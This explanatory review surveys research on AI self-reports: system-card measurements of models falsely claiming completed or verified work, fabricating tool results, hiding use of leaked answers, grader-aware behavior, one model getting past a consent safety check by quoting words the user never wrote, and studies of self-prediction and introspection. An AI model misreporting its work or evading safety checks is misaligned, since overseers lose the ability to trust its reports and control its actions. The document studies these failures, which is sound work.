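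When asked only for a change that would alter its answer, o3 succeeded every time, but often by making an extreme change. Asked to turn a house priced below the threshold into one above it, o3 chose the largest possible house, with 10,000 square feet and five bedrooms, in 46% of cases. Such a change reveals almost nothing about where the model's answer would change. When asked for the smallest sufficient change, models usually changed too little. On a task about personal income, their average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the exact smallest change more than 32% of the time on any dataset.

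The failures had little to do with calculation, because o3 always judged correctly which of several changes was smallest. In its written reasoning, a DeepSeek-R1 model made no attempt to predict its own answers and treated the task as a question about some other system. Telling the model to predict its own behavior step by step raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because their tasks require different knowledge. Almost any competent reader can reverse the verdict of a film review by replacing "terrible" with "great", without knowing anything about the model that will classify it. To find the house size at which its answer changes, o3 needs information about itself. The improvement with model size that Kalyvas and colleagues found may therefore reflect better understanding of language rather than better self-knowledge. The seven models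 in the stricter test are now old, so its results may not hold for current ones.

### Why the improvement levels off

The plateau in Mayne and colleagues' results counts against the strongest form of the relocation account, in which persuasive errors replace obvious ones. Misleading explanations became about half as common between the smallest models and the larger ones, then leveled off, even though developers probably checked few explanations of this kind. If the strongest form were true, the rate should have risen again among the most capable models. The plateau is compatible with the milder form, in which errors persist where nobody checks. But the study didn't compare explanations that developers had checked during training with ones they hadn't, so it can't show that checking made the difference.

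The measure itself accounts for some of the plateau. An explanation counts as highly misleading whenever all five observers are wrong after reading it, even if they would have been wrong without it. The size of the gain also depends on the observers. Explanations removed about a third of the three weaker observers' errors but less than a quarter of the two stronger observers' errors, judging by the published accuracies. The Qwen 3 models' explanations also averaged only 135 words, which is too short to describe how a model would weigh every combination of a dozen facts.

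Randomness in the models' answers explains only part of why the measured gains fall short of 100%. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly and calculated the gain for an ideal observer who always knew the model's most likely answer. It was 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, while the measured gain was about 35% for both. However, nobody has measured how close the best possible explanation could bring a real observer to this limit.

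Missing incentives most likely cause the rest. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, like Blandfort and Pawar, point out that neither pretraining nor common forms of post-training reward a model for knowing its own behavior. A larger model can give better explanations by understanding the task better, but once it understands the task well, training doesn't push it to learn about its own behavior.

The Olmo 3 checkpoints give this some support. The gain stayed flat or fell during pretraining, then rose during post-training to 34% in the final 32-billion-parameter version, about the same as GPT-5.2. One round of training on ordinary instructions lowered it. The content of training therefore affected explanations even when size stayed the same, but this evidence comes from one model family, whose post-training did not target faithful explanations.

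If incentives are the cause, the plateau is evidence only against the view that greater capability is enough, and does not show which of the two accounts is right. Mayne and colleagues suggest using simulatability gain as a training reward, which would test the incentive explanation directly. If a model trained this way stayed near 35%, the cause would have to be something else, such as the measure or a limit on what models can report about themselves. The newest models in their study date from late 2025, so the plateau may already have moved.

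## Do newer models report their own work more truthfully?

In Anthropic's tests, newer models make fewer false claims about the work they have done. The evidence that they have become more open about shortcuts is much weaker. Developers can check claims of completed work against a log. Both the training account and the relocation account predict fewer errors where developers check, so the important question is how far the improvement extends beyond those checks.

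Most of the measurements come from system cards, the reports that developers publish on a new model's tested abilities and risks.

### Final reports that contradict the record

In reinforcement learning, each attempt a model makes at a task in a simulated environment is called an episode. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes an automated classifier that flags episodes in which the model's final report contradicts what it did. Anthropic applied the classifier to the training of every model it had released since Opus 4.6.

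The fairest comparison uses environments that the earliest of these models also trained in. In those environments, the classifier flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6, 0.46% for Sonnet 4.6, and between 0.16% and 0.30% for later models. Mythos 5.1's rate was 0.18%, about 70% lower than Opus 4.6's but no better than the best of the models between them. Across all their training, the rate fell from about 0.45% for Opus 4.6 to 0.20% for Fable 5, but each model trained on a different mix of environments, which may explain part of that fall.

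Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher. The trend could also be misleading if newer models' false reports are harder to recognize. Suppose 1% of final reports are false for both an old model and a new one. If the classifier catches 59% of the old model's false reports and 18% of the new one's, it will produce Anthropic's figures with no change in honesty. There is no evidence that this happened, but the flagged rate alone can't rule it out.

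A higher success rate could also explain the fall. If Opus 4.6 had failed at 30% of these tasks and Mythos 5.1 at 10%, and every flagged report concealed a failure, Opus 4.6 would have misreported 2.0% of its failures and Mythos 5.1 would have misreported 1.8%, which is almost no improvement.

These episodes are also among the most closely checked work a model does, since its score depends on them. At the start of its reinforcement learning, Mythos 5.1 referred to some form of grading in its reasoning in most of the longer coding episodes, even where the instructions hadn't mentioned any. A low rate of false reports under these conditions is compatible with scale either reducing confabulation or only moving it.

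### Summaries of work that failed

A test in the June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave every model the same failures to summarize, so differing success rates didn't affect the comparison. Anthropic collected coding transcripts from earlier training runs in which tests had failed, requested features were missing, or the model had made design decisions without approval. It presented each transcript to the tested model as the model's own work and asked for a summary. Some requests were neutral, and others began with praise, such as "Looks like you did a great job!" A summary counted as dishonest if it didn't mention the failures.

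Older Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. Mythos 5 gave them much less often, but slightly more often than Opus 4.8, a less capable model. These results are the best evidence that honesty about failed work has improved, because a model can't raise its score by failing less. The result for Opus 4.8 also suggests that greater capability was not the main cause of the improvement.

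The size of the improvement is less certain. Anthropic chose transcripts in which the original model had misled the user in its summary. If an older Claude model wrote them, similar models would probably make the same omissions, and the comparison would exaggerate the progress since then. The transcripts were also shorter than those in which Anthropic has seen similar failures in real use. Anthropic calls this group of tests relatively simple, but it expects models that do better on the summaries to do better in practice too.

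For another test in the same card, Anthropic wrote 500 prompts that asked a model to run code, read a file or query a database, but gave it no tool for doing so. Mythos 5, the most capable of the models tested, made up a result in 13% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.8, 11% for Opus 4.7 and 15% for Mythos Preview. (Opus 4.6 did worse, but Anthropic had built the test from prompts on which that model failed.) Anthropic links the result to Mythos 5's general tendency to attempt an answer, which also made it abstain less on factual questions.

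### Shortcuts that go unmentioned

A report can mislead by leaving something out, even if every statement in it is true. Anthropic tested models for this by giving them coding tasks whose solutions they could find in the files they were working with. For example, a newer release of the software might already include the fix, or someone might have made the fix earlier and then reversed it. The models could use the solution without breaking out of the test environment, so Anthropic checked whether they told the user where the answer came from.

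Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without saying so 70.1% of the time. Opus 5, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had higher rates. Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 had lower ones, but the sample was too small to distinguish them from Mythos 5.1. The results show no steady improvement from older models to newer ones.

This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.18% of training episodes flagged for contradictions, because the tasks were different. But a classifier that looks for contradictions would miss most of these cases, because a summary that accurately describes the fix but omits its source doesn't contradict the log.

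Anthropic's automated behavioral audit found a similar difference. In about 4,100 sessions, one model played an investigator and put the tested model in simulated situations, and a judge model scored the results. Mythos 5.1 made fewer false claims of completed tasks than earlier models and was much less likely to misrepresent the files and messages it had received. But it scored about the same as other recent models on important omissions and on failing to disclose its own bad or lazy behavior.

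The relocation account predicts this pattern, in which the errors easiest to catch decline and the others remain. The training account can also explain it. Every summary leaves out most of what happened, so a dishonest omission is harder to define than a false claim, and training against omissions may be less advanced.

A test on Anthropic's internal systems shows that some omissions depend on how bad the truth would look. Anthropic gave models problems to solve using company data, with permissions loose enough that the answers could leak to them. When the instructions described using leaked information as cheating, every Claude model became less likely to mention the leak in its final explanation. Even when explicitly asked to report leaks, Mythos 5 failed to do so in about a quarter of the episodes where it had seen one. When asked about the leaks afterwards, the models admitted to them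 in the vast majority of cases, as Greenblatt's models usually did.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 were the only models that reported a leak without being asked. This suggests that newer models can learn to disclose more, though their disclosure remains unreliable.

### False reports in everyday use

Anthropic also examined 886 everyday internal uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5. It used Claude to pick out clear, fixable problems and mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make, then grouped them by type. Three of the groups involve false or unverified claims.

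| Problem | Uses | Share of 886 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 | 4.6% |
| Reported work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 | 1.8% |
| Invented key details it had never observed | 3 | 0.3% |

In one case from the second group, the model edited a workflow for reporting revenue and told the user that it had "verified end-to-end" that the change worked. It had checked the code but had not run the workflow, which failed as soon as the user tried it. In a case from the third group, the model was looking for security flaws in a system that stores passwords and similar credentials. It opened a test session to see whether two credentials with the same name would conflict, did nothing there, and then reported a conflict. When the user asked for proof, the model looked at the session and found no activity.

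The rate in the second group is about nine times the 0.20% that the training classifier flagged for the same model. Much of that gap may come from the methods. The classifier flagged only blatant contradictions, while the review of everyday use had a lower threshold. Everyday sessions can also be long (one of Anthropic's examples ran to more than 480 turns), which gives the model many chances to make a false claim in each one. With only 16 cases, the true rate for this kind of use could plausibly be from 1.1% to 2.9%.

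The count probably misses some milder cases. Anthropic separately described four sessions it considered typical. In one, the model presented its code as "verified by tonight's run" although it had changed the code after that run. The user had to press it to test the final version. Anthropic still rated the session largely successful. A user who didn't know about the later changes would have had no reason to question the claim.

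These figures matter because they come from real work, but they cover only one model at one company. To find out whether everyday reports are improving, Anthropic would need to apply the same review to successive models doing comparable work.

### Confabulated or knowingly false?

All these evaluations compare a report with a record, so they don't show what information the model was using when it wrote the report. A false claim that the tests passed is a confabulation if the model wrote it without drawing on the log, and a knowing misstatement if the model had the correct information and wrote something else. Anthropic's training classifier would flag both, although Anthropic labels what it detects "lying about its own work".

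Requiring a model to reread its log before it writes a summary should help with confabulation, but it would do little for a model that already represents the failure internally and leaves it out of the summary.

Anthropic looked for knowing misstatements with a natural language autoencoder, which converts a network's internal activity at a particular word into a short English description. In one session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and proposed two strategies. It reported that the second "wins decisively" in its runs, although it could not run code. The autoencoder's output at those words described the model as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment".

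In other sessions, the tool's descriptions suggested a sincere mistake. Sometimes the model took an important action that the user hadn't requested, while the descriptions indicated that the model internally represented the user as having approved it. If the descriptions were accurate, a statement such as "you approved this" would be a confabulation, because it would match the model's internal state but not anything the user had said.

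A similar false approval occurred in real use at Anthropic. Fable 5.1 wanted to delete a job to free computing power, but a safety check required the user's explicit consent. The model got past the check by quoting words the user had never written. The transcript doesn't show whether the model mistakenly believed the user had approved or made up the quotation to get past the check. Anthropic's monitoring found such workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs.

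In a third case, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to search a collection of papers exhaustively. The model made one query, declared that there were no relevant papers and stopped. The descriptions referred to a nearly exhausted token budget, although the model had 2.43 million tokens left. The false conclusion may therefore have come from a mistake about the budget that the model never mentioned, somewhat like the imaginary time limits Greenblatt encountered.

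This evidence has serious limits. The tool can invent content. Anthropic cautions that a description shows only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about that concept. The researchers also applied the tool mainly to transcripts they already found concerning, so the examples can't show how often models knowingly make false statements. Representing a statement as invented also doesn't prove an intent to mislead, since a novelist does the same. In the browser game case, the model may have been producing text typical of testing notes.

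Knowing misstatements are easier to identify in MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own stated belief under pressure. On 904 prompts, Mythos 5.1 was less honest than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. When instructed to assert that the moon landing was faked, for example, it wrote in its reasoning that the claim was false but made it anyway, partly because it judged the harm to be low.

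MASK tests the claims a model makes about the world when instructed to, not its reports of its own work. Mythos 5.1 became less honest on MASK while making fewer false claims of completed work than earlier models, so an improvement in one kind of honesty evidently doesn't guarantee an improvement in another.

### Gaps in the audit

The automated audit covers far more situations than any single test, but Anthropic lists seven possible blind spots. Its scenarios differ from real use, and flaws in its simulated computers can show the model that it is being tested. The audit has limited coverage of very long sessions, of several models working together and of languages other than English. It doesn't examine subtle misbehavior after a user has tricked a model into bypassing its safeguards, and it includes too few tasks that are impossible without breaking the rules.

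Long sessions are probably the most important of these gaps for work reports. When a session outgrows the text a model can handle, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. The final report may then rely on that summary, so an early false claim could survive even if the model reviews everything it still has. Anthropic simulates this process only to a limited extent. Greenblatt saw the most overselling on large and difficult tasks, where the audit is least informative.

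A similar problem arises when several models work together, because one model's report may be the only evidence another has. In one of the everyday sessions, Mythos 5 was investigating errors after a software release. It relied on a report from another copy of Claude and blamed the release for an alert that had gone off about three and a half minutes before the change took effect. It corrected the mistake only after the user questioned it.

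Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review a draft of its Mythos 5.1 assessment. Mythos 5 noted that the list of blind spots omitted some known gaps, such as thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviors. Anthropic replied that some behaviors are too rare to characterize with any feasible number of tests. Recent incidents give a practical reason for concern, because outside evaluators caught them and Anthropic's internal tests did not.

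### Does the presence of a grader matter?

An experiment on a different version of Mythos 5 gives more direct evidence about reports that nobody checks. Anthropic identified patterns of internal activity associated with being graded and suppressed them while the model worked on coding tasks. The model was then less likely to flag minor decisions as judgment calls, draw attention to its own good conduct, or declare that it had followed instructions. It also received less reward for its behavior.

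The model's representations of grading were much weaker in ordinary use at Anthropic than in the training environments that rewarded these habits. Some of the ways the model presents its work therefore seem to depend on whether it expects a grader. When the researchers made training tasks look more like real use, the habits became less common, but grader awareness fell only modestly, so other differences between training and real use must matter too.

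This supports the relocation account's claim that models learn to write for graders, but it doesn't show that they become less truthful without graders. The affected habits were mostly matters of style, and some may never have been useful. A model that stops praising its own conduct may even give a better report. Anthropic did not quantify other effects, such as any change in how often models falsely claim to have finished work, which would be the most informative measurement to add.

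### The newest models

Good test results are harder to interpret for the models that followed Mythos 5.1. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic said made their behavior in real use harder to predict. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the new models communicate more clearly than their predecessors. Clearer writing can help a user notice a false claim, but it can also make the claim more convincing.

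Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised it to add a similar caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. OpenAI also clarified which of its alignment evaluations it had built after training. Those evaluations are more informative for this dispute because OpenAI could not have trained the model on them.

Claims about the quality of work are harder to check than claims that it is finished, and the newest Claude model still misjudges novelty. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's findings from an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on demanding scientific problems. Most participants said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without it. But the model, like its predecessors, overestimated the originality of minor variations on existing research, and Anthropic judged it "poorly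 calibrated with regard to novelty".

Claims that an idea is new are harder for a developer to check than claims that a program ran, because logs can't show novelty and someone has to know the relevant literature. Poor calibration about novelty may come from bad scientific judgment rather than a habit of overselling, and the exercise doesn't distinguish between the two. Either way, users can't yet rely on Mythos 5.2's account of how original its work is.

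## Do more capable models predict their own behavior better?

The largest study of self-prediction found no clear sign that self-knowledge improves with model capability. More capable models may predict their own behavior slightly more accurately than smaller ones, but mainly because they are better at predicting how AI assistants in general behave.

A model can correctly predict that it would refuse to help forge an invoice just from knowing how assistants tend to behave. The prediction would show self-knowledge only if it were based on the model's own tendencies.

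High accuracy doesn't show whether a model is using knowledge of itself or generic knowledge. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models to predict whether they would refuse each of 300 requests and their paraphrases, then sent the same requests in a new conversation. The predictions were right 80% to 96% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95.7% and Sonnet 4 scored 93.0%, but 60 of Sonnet 4's 63 errors were predicted refusals that didn't happen. Sonnet 4.5 no longer had this bias toward predicting refusal, and apart from the bias, it was slightly worse than Sonnet 4 at telling which requests it would refuse. Gondil had no outside predictor for comparison, so generic knowledge could account for all of the accuracy.

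### Training two models to predict one

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, devised the usual test for privileged access. They trained a model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, then trained a different model on the same examples. If both rely only on the examples, neither should be consistently better at predicting the first model's behavior. The first model should do better than the second if it can also draw on internal information.

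The questions concerned simple properties of short answers. For example, a model that would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should predict that the second character of its response will be "u". The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was less than one percentage point, which the researchers suspect reflects its weaker general ability.

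GPT-4o was then trained on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed its behavior. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Afterward, its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time. Many of the predictions therefore changed along with the behavior, as grounded reports should.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its answer internally and then reports the property it was asked about. This would explain why the models failed on longer outputs, such as predicting the main character's name in a story they would write. The advantage in self-prediction also disappeared on a more practical question, whether a model would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

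Later attempts have had mixed results. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained two models with about 8 billion parameters to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Each model predicted the other's answers as well as the other model predicted its own. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage for a model predicting itself.

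A model's advantage in predicting itself may not come from introspection. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that every model is more similar to itself than to any other model. They asked 21 open models which of two sentences was better English, and compared each model's answers with the probabilities that it and the other models gave the sentences. The more similar two models were, the more closely one's answers matched the other's probabilities. After accounting for similarity, they found no extra match between a model's answers and its own probabilities. These models weren't trained to predict themselves, so the result doesn't refute Binder and colleagues. But it shows that tests of introspection should compare a model with one very similar to it.

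In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that simulating one's own answer is a form of privileged access, but argue that it doesn't require a model to monitor its own states. A model can predict that the second letter of its answer will be "u" by starting to produce "Fuji", without representing anything about how it does so.

### Taking the self out of the question

Blandfort and Pawar studied tendencies across many situations rather than single answers. Their nine evaluations cover demographic bias, exam knowledge, giving in to users, reward hacking (here, choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points), lying, misuse of tools, breaking or getting around an airline's rules, and harmful acts such as blackmail. They compared fifteen prediction methods on twelve model setups. Six were small or medium-sized models, and the other six were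 Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

Each evaluation measures a model's behavior under several conditions. In the test of whether models give in to users, each condition is an exam subject, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user insists on a different one. The model predicts this rate for each subject. Its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates, so a high score requires predicting which subjects have higher rates. A model that predicts the same rate for every subject scores zero, even if that rate matches its overall average.

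The measured rates are noisy because the researchers used only 20 questions per subject. If a model's true rate is 30%, the measured one could easily be anywhere from 10% to 50%, so even a perfect predictor of the true rates would score below 1. The best possible score, called the noise ceiling, is the square root of the correlation between repeated measurements. If that correlation is 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8. Blandfort and Pawar dropped cases with a ceiling below about 0.71.

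To separate self-knowledge from generic knowledge, the experiments kept the information the same and changed who the question was about or who answered it. The table shows average correlations with the target model's behavior.

| Information given | Prediction used | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | Model's answer about itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | Model's answer about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
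| Record of the target's past behavior | Model's answer about itself | +0.19 |
| Record of the target's past behavior | Outside model's answer about the target | +0.28 |
| Exact test items | Model's answer about itself | +0.24 |
| Exact test items | Model's answer about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Exact test items | Average of other models' answers about themselves | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | Average of their rates, with no question asked | +0.53 |

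Giving the model more information improved its predictions, but even with the exact test items they typically reached only 27% of the noise ceiling. The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is small enough to be chance, so the generic question worked about as well as asking the model about itself.

The +0.35 overstates how well the other models predict, because averaging several predictions cancels some of their individual errors. A fairer comparison takes one model's answers at a time and tests whether they fit its own behavior better than other models' behavior. With the exact items, the answers correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behavior and at 0.25 with other models'.

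Models' answers about AI agents in general fit their own behavior barely better than they fit other models' behavior. This is evidence that the models weren't answering the generic question by predicting what they would do themselves, which would have put self-knowledge into the generic answers. Answers produced that way should fit a model's own behavior clearly better.

After the researchers controlled for the behavior that models share, predictions from the exact items still correlated weakly (0.12) with the remaining variation in behavior. This could reflect self-knowledge, or general insight into the items that the other models' average behavior did not capture.

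### Frontier models against smaller ones

Frontier models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher than those of smaller models, with a plausible range of −0.12 to +0.17 for the true difference. The study therefore found no clear improvement, though a modest one remains possible. This comparison used only four evaluations, leaving out those in which some frontier models' behavior hardly varied. When given the exact items, frontier models scored 0.36 and smaller ones 0.32, but the frontier models' answers matched the smaller models' behavior about as well as their own.

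Reasoning had a similar effect. Turning it on for GPT-5.5 improved its predictions about itself by 0.06 and its predictions about agents in general by 0.26. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that reasoning helps a model work out what an assistant would do with the items, but not which tendencies are its own. Across all twelve entries, more capable models tended to give somewhat better self-reports, but with so few entries this could be chance.

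Studies of other kinds of self-prediction give more evidence that it improves with capability. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks. All the models were overconfident. More capable Claude models were better at telling which tasks they would solve, but more capable Llama and GPT models generally were not. The Claude models may have learned to judge how hard a task is for any model, rather than for themselves in particular. On longer tasks, every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked.

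*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2026) uses games instead of self-reports to test models. In one game, a model could answer a question or pass it to a simulated teammate. Even after controlling for visible signs of difficulty, the models' choices depended weakly on whether they could answer correctly, and newer models did better. In another game, the model was told that its previous answer, which it couldn't see, was wrong, and it had to give a different one. To do this reliably, it had to know what it would have said. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini did this on both sets of questions in a way that simpler strategies couldn't explain. Since GPT-4o Mini is a small model, the ability probably depends more on post-training than on size.

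### The flattering bias

The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behavior, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When models were given the exact items, the gap was 9 points. On exam knowledge, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves.

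Models' self-reports made from a description alone were on average 19 points below the measured rates, while their answers about agents in general were 7 points below. The more flattering answer was sometimes more accurate, however. On reward hacking, models overestimated the rate for agents in general by 31 points and underestimated their own by only 2. Blandfort and Pawar added the comparison between the two questions after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they had planned.

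The predictions also depended on how the question was worded. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that it would choose the higher-scoring option 75% of the time on average. When the researchers explained that this meant picking a wrong answer for points, its prediction fell to zero.

The smaller models might have been concealing their behavior, so Blandfort and Pawar gave them a way to answer without directly admitting to it. They asked how many behaviors on a list the model would engage in, with and without the sensitive one, and used the difference to calculate the model's predicted rate of the sensitive behavior. These predictions did not correlate with the models' actual behavior. This makes it less likely that the models knew their own rates and were hiding them, but Blandfort and Pawar say they can't fully distinguish ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

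### Training models on their own record

Blandfort and Pawar also trained each of four models on records of its own behavior. The models learned to predict how much more readily they would affirm a statement when the affirmative answer was "yes" than when it was "no". On new categories of questions, the correlation between Llama 3.3 70B's predictions and its behavior rose from 0.46 to 0.93.

However, the training also changed the behavior that the models were learning to predict. A self-report learned from earlier behavior can therefore be out of date as soon as training ends, so researchers have to measure the behavior again. The gains were also narrow, since training on rates for one family of questions produced no broad improvement on the nine evaluations.

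The researchers then used the same kind of training as Binder and colleagues. Llama's accuracy in predicting properties of single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for its self-reports about general tendencies rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Three other models showed the same pattern.

Blandfort and Pawar offer a tentative explanation. While a model processes a prompt, its internal activity already contains information about the answer it is about to give, and training can teach it to report that information. A tendency to give in to 30% of users exists only as a pattern across many prompts, so training can teach the model the figure as a fact but not how to read it from its current state.

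### The case for privileged access

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, reached a more positive conclusion. They define introspection as forming accurate beliefs about one's own policy, meaning the probabilities with which a model chooses each output. Their Introspect-Bench has four tasks, none of which allows written reasoning before a prediction:

- predicting a particular word in the model's own future response
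- predicting how it would resolve an ethical dilemma after reasoning step by step
- identifying which of several similar prompts led to a text it wrote
- writing clues from which a new copy of itself can guess a secret word

On average, a model did better at these tasks when it was the target than other models did with the same target, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.021). Naphade and colleagues conclude that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies.

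Their control is weaker than the one Binder and colleagues used, because the other models weren't trained on the target's behavior. If a model predicts the third word of its response by starting to answer, its prediction will match its own response better than another model's. Song and colleagues' point about similarity therefore fully applies. They also didn't ask about AI agents in general.

In the dilemma task, GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has access to its longer-term behavior. But they also found that asking Qwen3-32B for a prediction spread its attention more widely over the prompt, which they think leads to a more careful analysis. If so, predictions may be closer to later choices because the model analyzes the dilemma more carefully, rather than because it has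 access to its later behavior.

Introspect-Bench scores don't rise steadily with capability either. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 66.7%, ahead of the newer Gemini 3 Flash at 62.6%, while Hermes 4, with 405 billion parameters, came last at 55.8%.

The three main studies used the same idea of comparing a model with an outside predictor, but they tested different things.

| Study | What the model predicts | Compared with | Advantage in predicting itself |
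|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A property of one short answer | Another model trained on the same examples | 13 to 17 points between Llama and GPT-4o |
| Naphade and colleagues | Mostly single answers and choices | Other models with no training on the target | Present on average |
| Blandfort and Pawar | Rates of behavior across situations | Fit of the same answers to other models' behavior | 0.02 in correlation |

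The results are compatible if models can anticipate the answer they are about to give but don't know how they usually behave. Mayne and colleagues found that models' own explanations had a small advantage over those of other models, which also fits, since each explanation concerned a single decision.

Similarity between models can also hide self-knowledge. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would answer a question correctly. Classifiers that read another model's activity did about as well, partly because the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions. On factual questions where the models differed, classifiers that read the model's own activity had an advantage of about 5%, but they had none on math. This shows that a model contains some private information about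 whether it will be right, but it doesn't show that the model can report it.

Blandfort and Pawar allowed for this by estimating how much of the measurable variation in behavior was specific to each model. The share was only about 4% for exam knowledge, so a failure to find self-knowledge there means little, and about 97% for breaking the airline's rules, where a model had much more to know about itself.

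### Accurate on average, wrong about the exceptions

These results count against the view that greater capability is enough to remove confabulation. They fit better with the view that incentives matter, since the models could learn about themselves, if only narrowly, when training rewarded it. They also fit the mild version of the relocation account, because developers rarely check models' reports about their general tendencies, and those reports have stayed poor. They don't support the stronger version, in which such reports get worse. A flattering bias that grew with model size would provide some support, but Blandfort and Pawar break the bias down only by evaluation.

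A model's self-reports can become more accurate just because it has learned how assistants generally behave. Suppose a model shares 95 of its 100 tendencies with the typical assistant. If it learns exactly how a typical assistant behaves and describes itself that way, it will be right about those 95 and wrong about the five that make it unusual. A developer who saw its accuracy rise from 80% to 95% might conclude that the model had gained self-knowledge, but its answers would stay the same if any of its own tendencies changed.

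Training can also make a model's self-reports accurate by changing its behavior instead of the reports. If developers train a model to act like the assistant it already describes, its self-reports become true, but the reports still don't depend on what the model does.

A developer most needs to know about the five exceptions, and there is some evidence that generic knowledge does not predict them well. In the airline evaluation, where models differed most, the average behavior of other models and the answers to the generic question each had a correlation of −0.09 with the target model's behavior. The model's own predictions did little better, at +0.11. These correlations are very uncertain because each covers only seven conditions.

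The evaluation of tool misuse puts a model under increasing pressure to use a forbidden tool when a safe one is available. When given a description of this situation, every model said it would never use the forbidden tool, so the answers did not distinguish models that often misused it from those that rarely did. On average, the self-reported rates of misuse were 42 percentage points too low.

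## Can models read their own internal states?

Models can sometimes report a change in their own internal activity, but they usually miss it, and they often invent the details. If a model's reports could not draw on its internal states at all, scale could only make its confabulations more plausible. Experiments since October 2025 show that some models' reports do draw on these states, but only narrowly and unreliably, and most of the evidence concerns states that researchers created artificially.

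### How concept injection works

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic planted known concepts in Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything. Lindsey first had to find the pattern of activity that represents a concept such as bread. A model processes text through a stack of layers, each updating a long list of numbers for every token. Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded the numbers at one layer just before the reply, and subtracted the average of the numbers recorded when other words replaced "bread". The result, called a concept vector, is roughly what distinguishes bread from other topics.

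The researchers then told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. While the model processed the question and wrote its answer, they added the concept vector to its activity at the chosen layer. In control trials, they used the same text but added no vector.

Injecting a concept into a model tends to make the model talk about it. The model might therefore write "bread" and then infer from its own output that it had been thinking about bread. To rule this out, Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported noticing something before it mentioned the concept, and then named the concept correctly. In one example, the injected vector represented text in capital letters. Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported an injected thought, then connected it with loudness or shouting.

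### What the Claude models noticed

Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. The released models never falsely claimed an injection in 100 control trials. Success was most frequent for injections about two-thirds of the way through the layers. When Lindsey injected a concept in later layers, the model sometimes mentioned it without reporting an injection, or reported one only after writing the word. Random vectors had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then the model detected only 9 in 100.

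To check whether the vectors simply pushed the model toward answering "yes", Lindsey injected them during unrelated questions whose answer was obviously no. Affirmative answers did not become more common, but the explanation in the prompt did matter. When the prompt asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the rate of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model had recognized the injection.

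Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, did best, but capability did not clearly predict performance among the others. Variants post-trained to avoid refusals sometimes made many false claims of an injection. The base models, which had no post-training, also made many, and none of them named injected concepts more often than it falsely claimed an injection.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before that word, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting the concept after the word did not have this effect.

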